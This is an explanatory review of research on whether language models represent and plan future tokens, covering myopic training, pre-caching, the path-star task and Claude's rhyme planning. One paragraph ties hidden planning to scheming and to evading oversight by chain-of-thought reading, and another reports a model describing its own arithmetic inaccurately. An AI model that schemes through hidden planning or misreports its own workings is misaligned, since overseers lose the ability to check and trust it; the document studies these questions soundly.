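# Whether language models represent their own future behaviour: prediction, planning and self-models

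## What it would mean for a text predictor to represent its own future

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write whole essays by repeating this operation. Researchers who examine these networks from the inside have found that, partway through a sentence, they contain information about words that come later in it. Researchers disagree about whether this information is a by-product of predicting the next word well or whether some models choose a later word in advance and write towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the second in a rhyming couplet written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model. Information about later words may also not concern the model's own future, because a network trained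 on an enormous amount of human writing may represent how such writing tends to continue without representing anything about itself.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "planning". Some researchers use the term whenever they can read a later word from a network's internal state, while others also require proof that the network uses that information.

### How a transformer writes

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For each token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a series of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the hidden state at the first layer as encoding little more than which token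 is at that position. After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a second part that processes the vector at each position separately. Attention lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the scores, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The new token does not alter earlier hidden states, so a hidden state computed at the end of one line of verse stays available to every position in the next line and could carry a plan there. However, attention in each layer draws on the previous layer's output, so a result that first appears in layer 40 can reach later positions only from layer 41 onwards. The model can bring it back into the early layers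 only by writing it out as a token.

Training uses text that already exists. At every position, the network assigns a probability to the token that came next, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability. The loss, or error score, at each position measures only how well the network predicted that one token. Even so, the network could have a use for information about later tokens, for two reasons.

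The next token often depends on text that comes later. janus (2023) gives the example of chess in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. Working out how the opponent will reply helps to predict the next move in the record of a good game. English articles are a simpler example, since the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows.

The other reason is attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out the argument by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the network's weights. The loss $\ell_j$ at position $j$ then depends on the weights at $j$ and at all earlier positions, because position $j$ draws on their hidden states. With the copies tied together again, as they are in practice, the training signal is the sum

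$$\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ adjust the computation at a position to better predict its own next token, while those with $j > i$ adjust the same computation to better predict later tokens. Ordinary training includes both, so an early hidden state can be shaped by its usefulness ten tokens later. In janus's illustration, a model that has just processed "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Wu and colleagues went on to test whether trained models do much work that helps only with later tokens (pre-caching), or whether the work that helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too (breadcrumbs).

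Neither reason gives the model an incentive to steer the text. During training the network always sees the true earlier tokens and never its own guesses (this is called teacher forcing), so a bad guess doesn't change the rest of the text. Training therefore rewards accurate prediction of what follows but, as janus stresses, not choosing tokens that would make the rest easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that this also weakens the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" is penalised once and then finds "an" in its input anyway. Developers now commonly follow this first stage of training with reinforcement learning on the model's own output, which removes that protection because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

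Teacher forcing also affects whether the future a model represents is its own. In training, the model predicts text that someone else wrote, but when it generates, the text that comes next is its own behaviour. The same hidden state, amounting to "an apology probably comes next", may therefore be a prediction about another writer during training and about the model itself during generation.

### Predictive representations, planning representations and self-models

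The weakest kind of representation in this debate is a predictive representation, a hidden state from which an observer can decode later text, whether or not the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen show how easily a state can meet this definition with a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose an observer trains a small classifier to predict, from the hidden state at "6", the number three places later. The classifier will always correctly answer 12, but the model need not have computed 12 at that point. To produce 8, it needs only the last number and the size of the step. The classifier has learned from its training examples that 6 goes with 12, whereas the model gets to 12 after printing 10. A model that repeats a single token forever is an even clearer example, because an observer can decode its whole future from any position even though there is nothing to plan.

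Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes, and a planning representation must meet two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an early representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The word must appear at position $n + k$, where $n$ is the input length and $k > 1$, so the next token does not count. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also changes the words in between so that the later word fits.

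Their second example shows how a model could meet one condition without meeting another. Given "The capital of Texas", a model continues with "is" and then "Austin". The hidden state at "Texas" may already represent Austin. If deleting that representation stopped the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the representation would be a cause of the later word, which is forward planning. But it probably has no effect on the "is" in between, since anyone can predict "is" after "The capital of Texas" without knowing what the capital is. Hanna and Ameisen did not run this experiment, but the example shows why an experiment that looks only at the final word cannot settle whether a representation of that word influenced the words before it. By contrast, if a representation of "accountant" makes a model continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" where it would otherwise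 have written "a", the later noun has shaped the word before it.

The two cases also differ in how training could have produced them. The "accountant" state is useful immediately because it helps the model predict the article, while the "Austin" state does not help it predict "is" and becomes useful only later. A model could therefore do much more of one than the other, and evidence about pre-caching does not apply to backward planning.

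*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction and calls the alternative to planning *improvisation*. Either process can produce the same second line of a couplet. An improvising model produces each token as it comes and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, while a planning model selects the rhyme word first and chooses the earlier words to lead up to it.

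A self-model represents how a particular system behaves, rather than how text in general continues. If a hidden state indicates that a bulleted list is coming because documents of this type usually contain one, it reflects knowledge about documents. A self-model would include facts about the network itself, such as that it tends to answer in lists or usually gets long multiplications wrong. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the representation should change if a different system were writing the same text.

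The difference is easy to miss when a model talks about itself. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computed an approximate sum, near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. Its answer was a good prediction of what a person would write, but it didn't describe what the model had done. This example concerns a finished computation, though, and a system could predict its own answers well without knowing how it reaches them.

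There are also hints in the other direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, the hidden states contained what the study calls traces of the Assistant monitoring its own behaviour. For example, a representation of the word "fictional" appeared when the model was writing as another character, and a representation of "BUT" appeared when the researchers had started its reply with text that went against its preferences. These are signs that the model represents what it is currently doing, which is less than anticipating what it will do. It is also disputed whether the Assistant's point of view counts as the model's own.

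### Reading hidden states and changing them

Four tools supply most of the evidence, and each supports a different kind of claim.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used linear probes on rhyming couplets. These probes multiply the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, add a constant and convert the result into probabilities. Given a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the probe uses the hidden state at the line break to predict the word that will end the second line, perhaps "night". If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. Ma and Rui point out that if the line-break position attends strongly to "fright", it will carry information about the word's sound even if no later computation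 uses it. Another risk, present in the counting example, is that the probe computes the property itself. Wu and colleagues guarded against this in an artificial task by probing only for quantities that a linear probe could not have computed from the inputs.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, here two first lines that call for different rhymes, then copies the hidden state at one position and layer from one run into the other and lets the model continue. If the second line now ends on the rhyme from the other run, the model was using the information at that place. Ma and Rui call a hidden state "planning-compatible" if a probe can read it, and a "causally active planning site" if replacing it redirects the rhyme. The stricter term still covers only forward planning, because the test scores the rhyme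 and ignores the words before it. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the model did not depend on that one place. The model may have drawn the rhyme directly from the word "fright" instead.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden state, or subtracting one, to push the output in a chosen direction. Nainani and colleagues use steering to test for backward planning. At an early position, they subtract a vector associated with a later word, then let the model continue from there. They count the result as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the target, and removes the target word from the text. They label a case "can't say" if the target word was already in the prompt, since the model may just have been attending to it, or if steering reduced the output to nonsense, since that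 would remove any word, planned or not. Tests that add a vector are also limited, because a model that adapts its sentence to an injected word can write towards a target but may never set one itself in ordinary use.

A feature is a direction in the hidden states that represents one concept. Researchers look for features because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. To find them, they train an auxiliary model to reproduce part of the network's computation using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. They then label each unit based on the texts that activate it. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California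 features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap was necessary because a map of features describes the auxiliary model, which only approximates the real one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat such maps as hypotheses to test by intervention, and they report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found appear simply to represent the planned word, and they are also active in other contexts. Such a feature is part of a plan when it is active before its word is due and the later text depends on it.

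### How claims about planning differ

Two researchers can both report that a model plans when they have found quite different things. The most obvious difference is how far ahead the planned word is. It may be two tokens away, at the end of the line, or in a paragraph the model has not begun. Nainani and colleagues criticise earlier work for always looking a fixed number of tokens ahead, a method that can miss a target at the end of a clause whose length varies.

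Representations of future text also differ in how specific they are. A hidden state may indicate the topic of the next paragraph, the sound a line must end on, or one exact word, and each constrains the earlier text differently. A model that must end a line on a certain sound has many words to choose from and can choose late, but one that must end on "rabbit" has to write a line in which that word makes sense.

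Models may also represent more than one option at once. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) call this branch awareness and measure it separately from the horizon, without using probes. They compress blocks of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes and calculate the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing the code for one part of the computation reduces uncertainty about the code for another. They compare these values only within a setting and do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. This caution is right, particularly for branches, because a predictor that is unsure how a text will continue will also carry traces of several continuations, without necessarily comparing them and choosing one.

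A model might form the target of its plan once, for example at the line break, and have every later position draw on that hidden state. Or it might work out the target again at each position from the prompt, arriving at the same answer every time. The finished text doesn't show which happened, but an intervention can. If the model stores its target in one place, a change there should divert everything that follows, while a model that recomputes its target will recover, because the prompt still contains what it needs. Nainani and colleagues' procedure classifies each token prediction separately, so it allows for a model that plans at one step and improvises at the next.

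Lastly, a plan may be hidden or written out. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning before the answer. If that reasoning includes an outline, later positions can attend to it without any hidden foresight. But a hidden plan can also lie behind the written reasoning. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, in which a hint in the prompt biased models towards a wrong answer and the models then often wrote reasoning that justified it. It argues that the models must have been considering the answer before they wrote the justification. That inference about order seems fair, and the reasoning does look like text written towards a known answer. But the answer was in the prompt, and Nainani and colleagues classify such cases as "can't say".

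Hidden content may not appear in the output at all. In one demonstration from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. They read its hidden states with a technique that lists the words each state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. The model wrote out the count, and the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

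The question matters in practice because developers and outside testers check models largely by reading what they write, including the chain of thought, and this does not reveal a plan that a model never writes down. Hanna and Ameisen connect such unwritten planning with scheming, in which a model works towards a goal that it conceals. Researchers have caught models scheming by reading their written reasoning, but a model that could do the same planning in its hidden states would leave no written evidence of it.

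## The view that foresight is a by-product of predicting the next token

On the deflationary view, a language model can carry information about words it has not yet written without planning them, because neighbouring stretches of text have much in common. A model partway through a recipe represents that the subject is baking because this helps it predict "flour", and the same representation makes "oven" easier to predict twenty words later. The hidden state therefore contains information about "oven", even if training shaped it only to predict "flour".

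This is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which Wu and colleagues contrast with pre-caching. Its main attraction is that it needs nothing beyond the task of predicting the next token. Two further arguments support it by questioning whether next-token training could produce anything more. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing lets a model avoid learning to look ahead even when a task requires it. The other argument, which is more general, is that a network with a fixed amount of computation for each token cannot search through possible continuations.

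### Removing the incentive to prepare

If useful information about the future comes free with predicting the next token, a model with no incentive to prepare for later tokens should do almost as well as an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call myopic training. The model still computes its predictions in the usual way, and each position still attends to the hidden states before it. The difference lies in how training assigns responsibility for errors. When the model makes an error at position $j$, myopic training treats the earlier hidden states as fixed numbers and adjusts only the computation at $j$ itself. The training signal loses all its terms with $j > i$:

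$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_i .$$

Later positions may still benefit from an earlier hidden state, but training never changes that state for their benefit.

More formally, a set of weights $\tilde\theta$ is myopic if it is the best choice for predicting the next token at each position, given that all earlier positions use $\tilde\theta$ as well:

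$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

The last argument of $\ell_i$ stands for the weights at position $i$, and the others for those at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such weights under certain conditions, including strong convexity, which means that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. The losses of real networks do not have this shape, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

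The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best unrestricted one. A large gap means that good predictions depend on pre-caching, while a small gap means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough. However, a small gap doesn't prove that a particular ordinary model avoids pre-caching, since preparing for later tokens might improve their predictions about as much as it worsens the prediction of the next token. Wu and colleagues estimated the effect on next-token prediction separately by training another model that takes its earlier hidden states from a finished ordinary model and can use all its own capacity to predict the next token. Any improvement over the ordinary model measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions.

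### A task that requires preparation

To see whether a transformer would pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which preparation pays. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the model has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and add up the sines.

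The networks had only two layers. In an efficient solution, every position computes $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer, although this is useless for its own output. A later position can then collect ten of these sines in the second layer and add them. A myopic model is not trained to compute the sine in advance, so the later position has to collect ten raw numbers in the second layer and compute all ten sines there, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

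Wu and colleagues measured the error with the Huber loss, which resembles squared error when errors are small, and divided the loss by $p$. This gives 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

| Probability $p$ that the sum is needed | Loss with myopic training | Loss with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

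At $p = 0.3$, the normally trained model's error was over 300 times smaller than the myopic model's. At $p = 1$, the myopic model did no better than always answering zero. At $p = 0.01$, the normally trained model still learned to prepare each sine, even though the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

The hidden states matched the efficient solution. After the first layer, a linear probe could recover the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, a single direction encoded the sum of the previous ten sines.

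Training on next-step prediction can therefore teach a transformer to compute something that is useful only at a later step. This refutes any version of the deflationary view in which such training cannot produce preparation. It leaves open whether predicting ordinary text requires such preparation. A stored sine is also only an intermediate result, which is much less than a representation of a word the model is going to write.

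### How much preparation language needs

Wu and colleagues then trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the true next token. It was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a third model that could not use earlier positions at all. The myopia gap was therefore 0.12, whereas removing context raised cross-entropy by 2.05. By this measure, the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context without any incentive to prepare for later tokens.

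A separate estimate also suggested that ordinary GPT-2 sacrifices very little next-token performance to prepare for later tokens. A model that used an ordinary GPT-2's representations of earlier tokens and concentrated on predicting the next one scored 3.26, an improvement of only 0.02. There was some sign of preparation on longer passages from books, where the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the beginning but fell behind as the context grew.

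These results are the best experimental evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis in small models. They are limited by the length of the training passages, since a model trained on 64-token passages cannot learn from them to prepare for something 200 tokens away.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of openly available models, using versions with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that the gap between normal and myopic training widened with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But they had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing Pythia models that had already gone through normal training. The gap may have widened because the larger models had more pre-caching to lose, or simply because they adapted differently to the new training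 rule. Comparing models trained from scratch would give stronger evidence.

Wu and colleagues also looked at the training signal in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Throughout training, the part concerning the present token was larger than the part concerning later ones. This fits the deflationary view, although a smaller signal can still affect what a model learns.

Arithmetic requires more preparation than prose. Wu and colleagues again used the GPT-2 architecture and trained models to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. The normal and myopic models both multiplied three-digit numbers by eight-digit ones almost perfectly, and both failed at eight digits by eight. They differed sharply between these extremes, such as at four digits by eight, where the normal model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

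A variation of the experiment suggests that the normal model does the extra work at positions where the next token is easy to predict. Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of ten. The padding zeros are trivial to predict, so a model could use their positions to work on the answer. The normal model improved with the padding, but the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps because the longer input made it harder to attend to the right digits.

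In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap between normal and myopic training on language than Wu and colleagues had. They trained tiny four-layer models on simple children's stories, also in 64-token pieces. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This complicates the idea that small models barely pre-cache and large ones do so more. The two studies' losses are not directly comparable because they used different texts and vocabularies, and since training lasted only 1,000 steps, the myopic models may just have been slower to learn. Still, GPT-2's gap of 0.12 may not be typical of small models.

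### Three sources of a feature's training signal

The myopia gap describes a whole model, so it cannot explain why a particular feature exists. Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal more finely. They take one hidden state, at position $i$ and layer $k$, and consider the routes through which prediction errors could have shaped the weights that compute it.

- In **direct learning**, the error on the immediately following token passes back through this hidden state.
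- In **pre-caching**, errors on later tokens pass back through it, because later positions attended to it.
- In **circuit sharing**, the signal does not pass through this hidden state at all. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful in one place also runs in others.

To separate them, Rofin and colleagues compute the loss $L_j$ at each position in the normal way and again with the training signal blocked at the chosen hidden state, which gives $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$. The whole gradient is then exactly the sum of three parts:

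$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla\big(L_i - L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla\big(L_j - L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}} .$$

Proponents of the deflationary view can also explain apparent foresight by circuit sharing, which is distinct from both breadcrumbs and pre-caching. Suppose a model learns to work out a rhyme because it needs one at the end of a line. The same weights run in the middle of the line, so a trace of the rhyme might appear there even if it helps predict neither the next word nor any later one. Myopic training does not remove this effect, because a myopic model also uses the same weights at every position.

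Rofin and colleagues tested the division on a small task. The model reads ten random tokens and then has to output the token that most often followed "A" among them. A natural solution is for the first layer to mark each token that comes after an "A" and for the second layer to collect the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next token during the random part, so myopic training doesn't directly reward making them. Normally trained models got the first output right about 99% of the time or better, compared with 76% for myopic models.

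They then applied the method to Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. Earlier researchers had found that a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves represents the state of the board. Some of that information doesn't help predict the next move, because flipping the piece on a certain square wouldn't change which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues wanted to know why the model represents such squares.

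They first trained a model and found the directions in its hidden states that represent the squares. They then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and order of games. At every step, they calculated how far each part of the signal moved each representation towards its final form, and added up the results. For squares that mattered to the next move, the 95% confidence interval for direct learning was 2.85 to 12.38. For squares that did not matter, it was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero. But for those squares, both pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) had a positive influence.

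The model tracked seemingly irrelevant squares partly because they were useful for later moves and, by the central estimates, more because of shared weights. It represented them less accurately than the squares it needed immediately. The experiment covered one training run and only the 16 central squares, and the intervals for the two influences overlap slightly, so their relative size is uncertain. Even so, it shows that a model can contain information about the future of a game for a reason unrelated to planning its next moves.

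### Looking ahead in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues could not retrain a large model in this way, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, they used an approximation. They took a published set of about 16,000 features from layer 15. For each feature, they found texts that activate it strongly, removed it at one position $i$ and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They then compared the later effects with the immediate one:

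$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

where $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for the token at position $j$. A high value means that the feature $w$ mostly affects later tokens, and under some simplifying assumptions it also estimates how much pre-caching contributed to the feature relative to direct learning. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, while one for class and method definitions in program code scored more than 13,000.

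If a model's foresight came from pre-caching, features with a high $Q$ should help most in predicting later tokens. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from the layer-15 hidden state, then measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the maps relied on. This alignment was negatively correlated with $Q$ at every distance, so features with mostly immediate effects tended to contribute more to predicting later tokens than pre-cached ones did. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

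This result is good evidence about the typical source of foresight over short distances in that model. However, it comes from a single layer, and a linear map can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. $Q$ also reflects only the finished model, and pre-caching may have had a different influence earlier in training. More importantly for the debate over planning, the correlation is taken across thousands of features, so a handful that represented a chosen rhyme word and were active only in verse would hardly affect it.

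### A path-finding task that defeats teacher forcing

A common objection to next-token predictors is that their mistakes accumulate. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this objection too weak, because a model that occasionally makes mistakes may still have learned how to choose good tokens, and separate software could catch the mistakes and backtrack. They argue that training itself can fail, so that the model never learns to predict the crucial token.

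Their example is a graph with several separate arms leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the starting point and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small instance with three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

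The model receives only the nine individual connections (9 → 1, 10 → 6, 8 → 2 and so on), in random order. If the start is 4 and the goal is 7, the correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

A person can solve this easily by working backwards from 7. The only connection into 7 comes from 2, the only one into 2 comes from 8, and the only one into 8 comes from 4. Reversing these steps gives the path 4, 8, 2, 7. A model that writes from left to right would have to do all of this before writing 8, because the start, 4, connects to 9, 8 and 5.

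Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to fit most of the answer. When it has to predict 2, the training text already contains 4 and 8, so it can find the connection that begins with 8 and copy its other end. It can then predict 7 from 2 in the same way. The model can make both predictions without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer.

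Copying does not work for 8, the first step. Once the model can predict the later numbers by copying, its errors on them disappear, which removes the training signal that could have helped it learn how the path fits together. Only the error on the first step remains. To get that step right, the model needs a chain of look-ups, and a single wrong link generally makes the answer no better than a guess. If there are $|C|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ look-ups, there are $|C|^l$ possible chains, and the error on the first step does not reveal whether a chain is partly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that learning from this signal alone takes time that grows exponentially with $l$.

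Their experiments supported this. They trained a small transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, on up to 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, all three found the right path about as often as guessing would, which is $1/d$ of the time for a graph with $d$ arms. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

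When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the path in reverse, the models learned it, because each step from 7 back to 4 needs only one look-up. They also replaced the true earlier steps with uninformative tokens, so the model had to predict every step from the original problem. Training on several future tokens at once in this way was often too difficult, but the models learned to find the path on some of the easier graphs.

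Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects story-writing, though they acknowledge that this would be hard to test. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on both. Its writer had to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model trained on the finished text can learn to produce the resolution from what precedes it without learning that the backstory had to be settled first. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how such a failure could spread when a model generates its own text, because one bad choice can lead to others.

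### When teacher forcing does not prevent looking ahead

Later experiments reproduced the failure but weakened the explanation for it. Frydenlund trained small models of four sizes, with 11 attempts at each size, and none learned the original task. He then asked for only the first step, which left no later tokens on which to cheat, and the models still failed. The mere presence of the cheat therefore cannot be what blocks the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument still holds in a narrower form, in which the cheat uses up guidance that the model needs, but this does not explain why the goal alone is not enough to teach the model.

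The outcome depends partly on how the prompt presents the graph. Frydenlund kept teacher forcing but listed the connections within each arm in order and put the question before the graph. Every attempt then succeeded, with two, three, four or five arms. When he shuffled the connections again, every attempt failed, even with the question first. Evidently, a model can learn to choose the correct first step under teacher forcing. But the ordered version makes the task much easier, because the correct first step always appears at a fixed distance before the goal. Frydenlund finds the result unsatisfying because it depends on this extra help.

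Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan (who also co-wrote the original argument) and colleagues give a stronger reply in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). They had the model memorise one very large graph instead of giving it a new graph in each prompt. Some training examples gave it single connections, in both directions. Others gave it the end of an arm and required the whole path from the centre. They then tested it on arms whose complete paths it had never seen. The model succeeded even on very large graphs, although it had failed on small ones when the graph was in the prompt.

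This is surprising if the model stores each connection as a separate fact, because it would again have to discover a long chain of look-ups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model had arranged its internal vectors for the points so that their similarity reflects distance in the graph, even between points that never appeared together in training. The model can then choose the first step by comparing the available points with the goal in one operation.

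The result counts against the idea that teacher forcing prevents a model from taking a distant goal into account. But it also favours the deflationary view, since the model does so without searching. Language is probably closer to this case than to the original task, at least for facts about words. A model has memorised which words rhyme with "fright", so it doesn't need to work them out from a list in the prompt.

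### A fixed amount of computation for each token

A transformer with forty layers applies all forty to every token, whether the next word is obvious or decides the plot. Wu and colleagues contrast this fixed amount of computation with human speakers, who think ahead as they talk. The same fact underlies the argument that language models do not really search. Searching means trying a continuation, judging where it leads, and going back if necessary to try another, and some problems require a very large number of these steps. According to this argument, a network with only forty layers before each token cannot carry out such a search, so its apparent foresight must be an association between the text so far and what usually follows.

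The premise is correct, and pre-caching does not remove the limit. Earlier positions can split the work, as when ten positions each compute one sine, but they do it in parallel. Information still moves from lower layers to higher ones, so a calculation with a hundred consecutive steps, each needing its own layer, does not fit into forty layers, however many positions are used. This is a good reason to doubt that a model internally compares long alternative drafts before it writes a paragraph.

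It does not rule out looking ahead over a few steps. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models without showing them the correct earlier steps, the successful models chose the correct first point before writing any of the path. A limited number of layers was enough for that, at least on the easier graphs. A model may also use what it has memorised instead of searching, as with the large graph. Choosing a rhyme is an easier problem, because the network could consider several candidate words in parallel.

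The limit also applies only to a single pass, and a model that writes out its reasoning can continue a calculation that one pass could not finish. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that transformers can solve more kinds of problems when they generate intermediate steps. A model could carry out a long search in its chain of thought and use its hidden states only for the little looking ahead that each step needs.

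### Why the origin of a feature does not settle its use

Models could still plan even if nearly all their features came from direct learning. Myopic training can be expected to produce an early representation of "accountant" that helps a model predict "an", and that representation may still be a plan. Its effect on "an" would count as direct under Rofin and colleagues' measure, so their finding that direct features contribute most to looking ahead is compatible with some of those features being plans.

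A model can also pre-cache without planning. The sines that the model computes in Wu and colleagues' task are a clear case of pre-caching, but they don't represent anything it will output, and they don't affect what it outputs before it uses them. Evidence that larger models pre-cache more is therefore only indirect evidence that they plan more.

Training history matters more for predicting which abilities a model is likely to have, but the experiments cover a limited range of models and training methods. The largest model has 2.8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments used reinforcement learning, which can score a whole answer and so reward an early choice for its later effects.

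## The view that models choose a later word first and write towards it

The planning view is that models sometimes use a representation of a later word as a plan, whatever role that representation originally had in training. Its proponents do not have to show that models always do this.

Verse shows why training on existing text could lead a model to choose a later word first. A poet who ends a line on "rabbit" has often chosen that word, or at least its sound, before writing the rest of the line, and the choice affects the earlier words. A model will predict those earlier words better if it has already worked out the likely rhyme. This also helps when the model writes verse itself, because a model that leaves the rhyme until the end could easily write a line that no rhyming word can sensibly complete. For example, "habit" fits after "His hunger was a powerful", but "rabbit" does not.

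### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced what had contributed to the word "rabbit", they found an important group of features at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the line's meaning combining at the last word to make "rabbit" likely.

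The token "it" at the end of the first line activates features for a rhyming sound, as in words ending in "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features activate features for particular words with that sound, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features are active at the line break, and they feed into features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit".

To test this account, the researchers changed features at the line break and measured which word followed "His hunger was like a starving". They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, typically −10 times. Without any change, the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, "habit" rose to 95%. When they suppressed the rhyming sound instead, the model favoured animals that do not rhyme with "grab it", such as "jaguar" and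 "cobra". Adding a different sound, "ee", made "chimpanzee" the most likely ending. In these last two cases, the model still favoured animals that fit the line, but the features at the line break determined how their names sounded.

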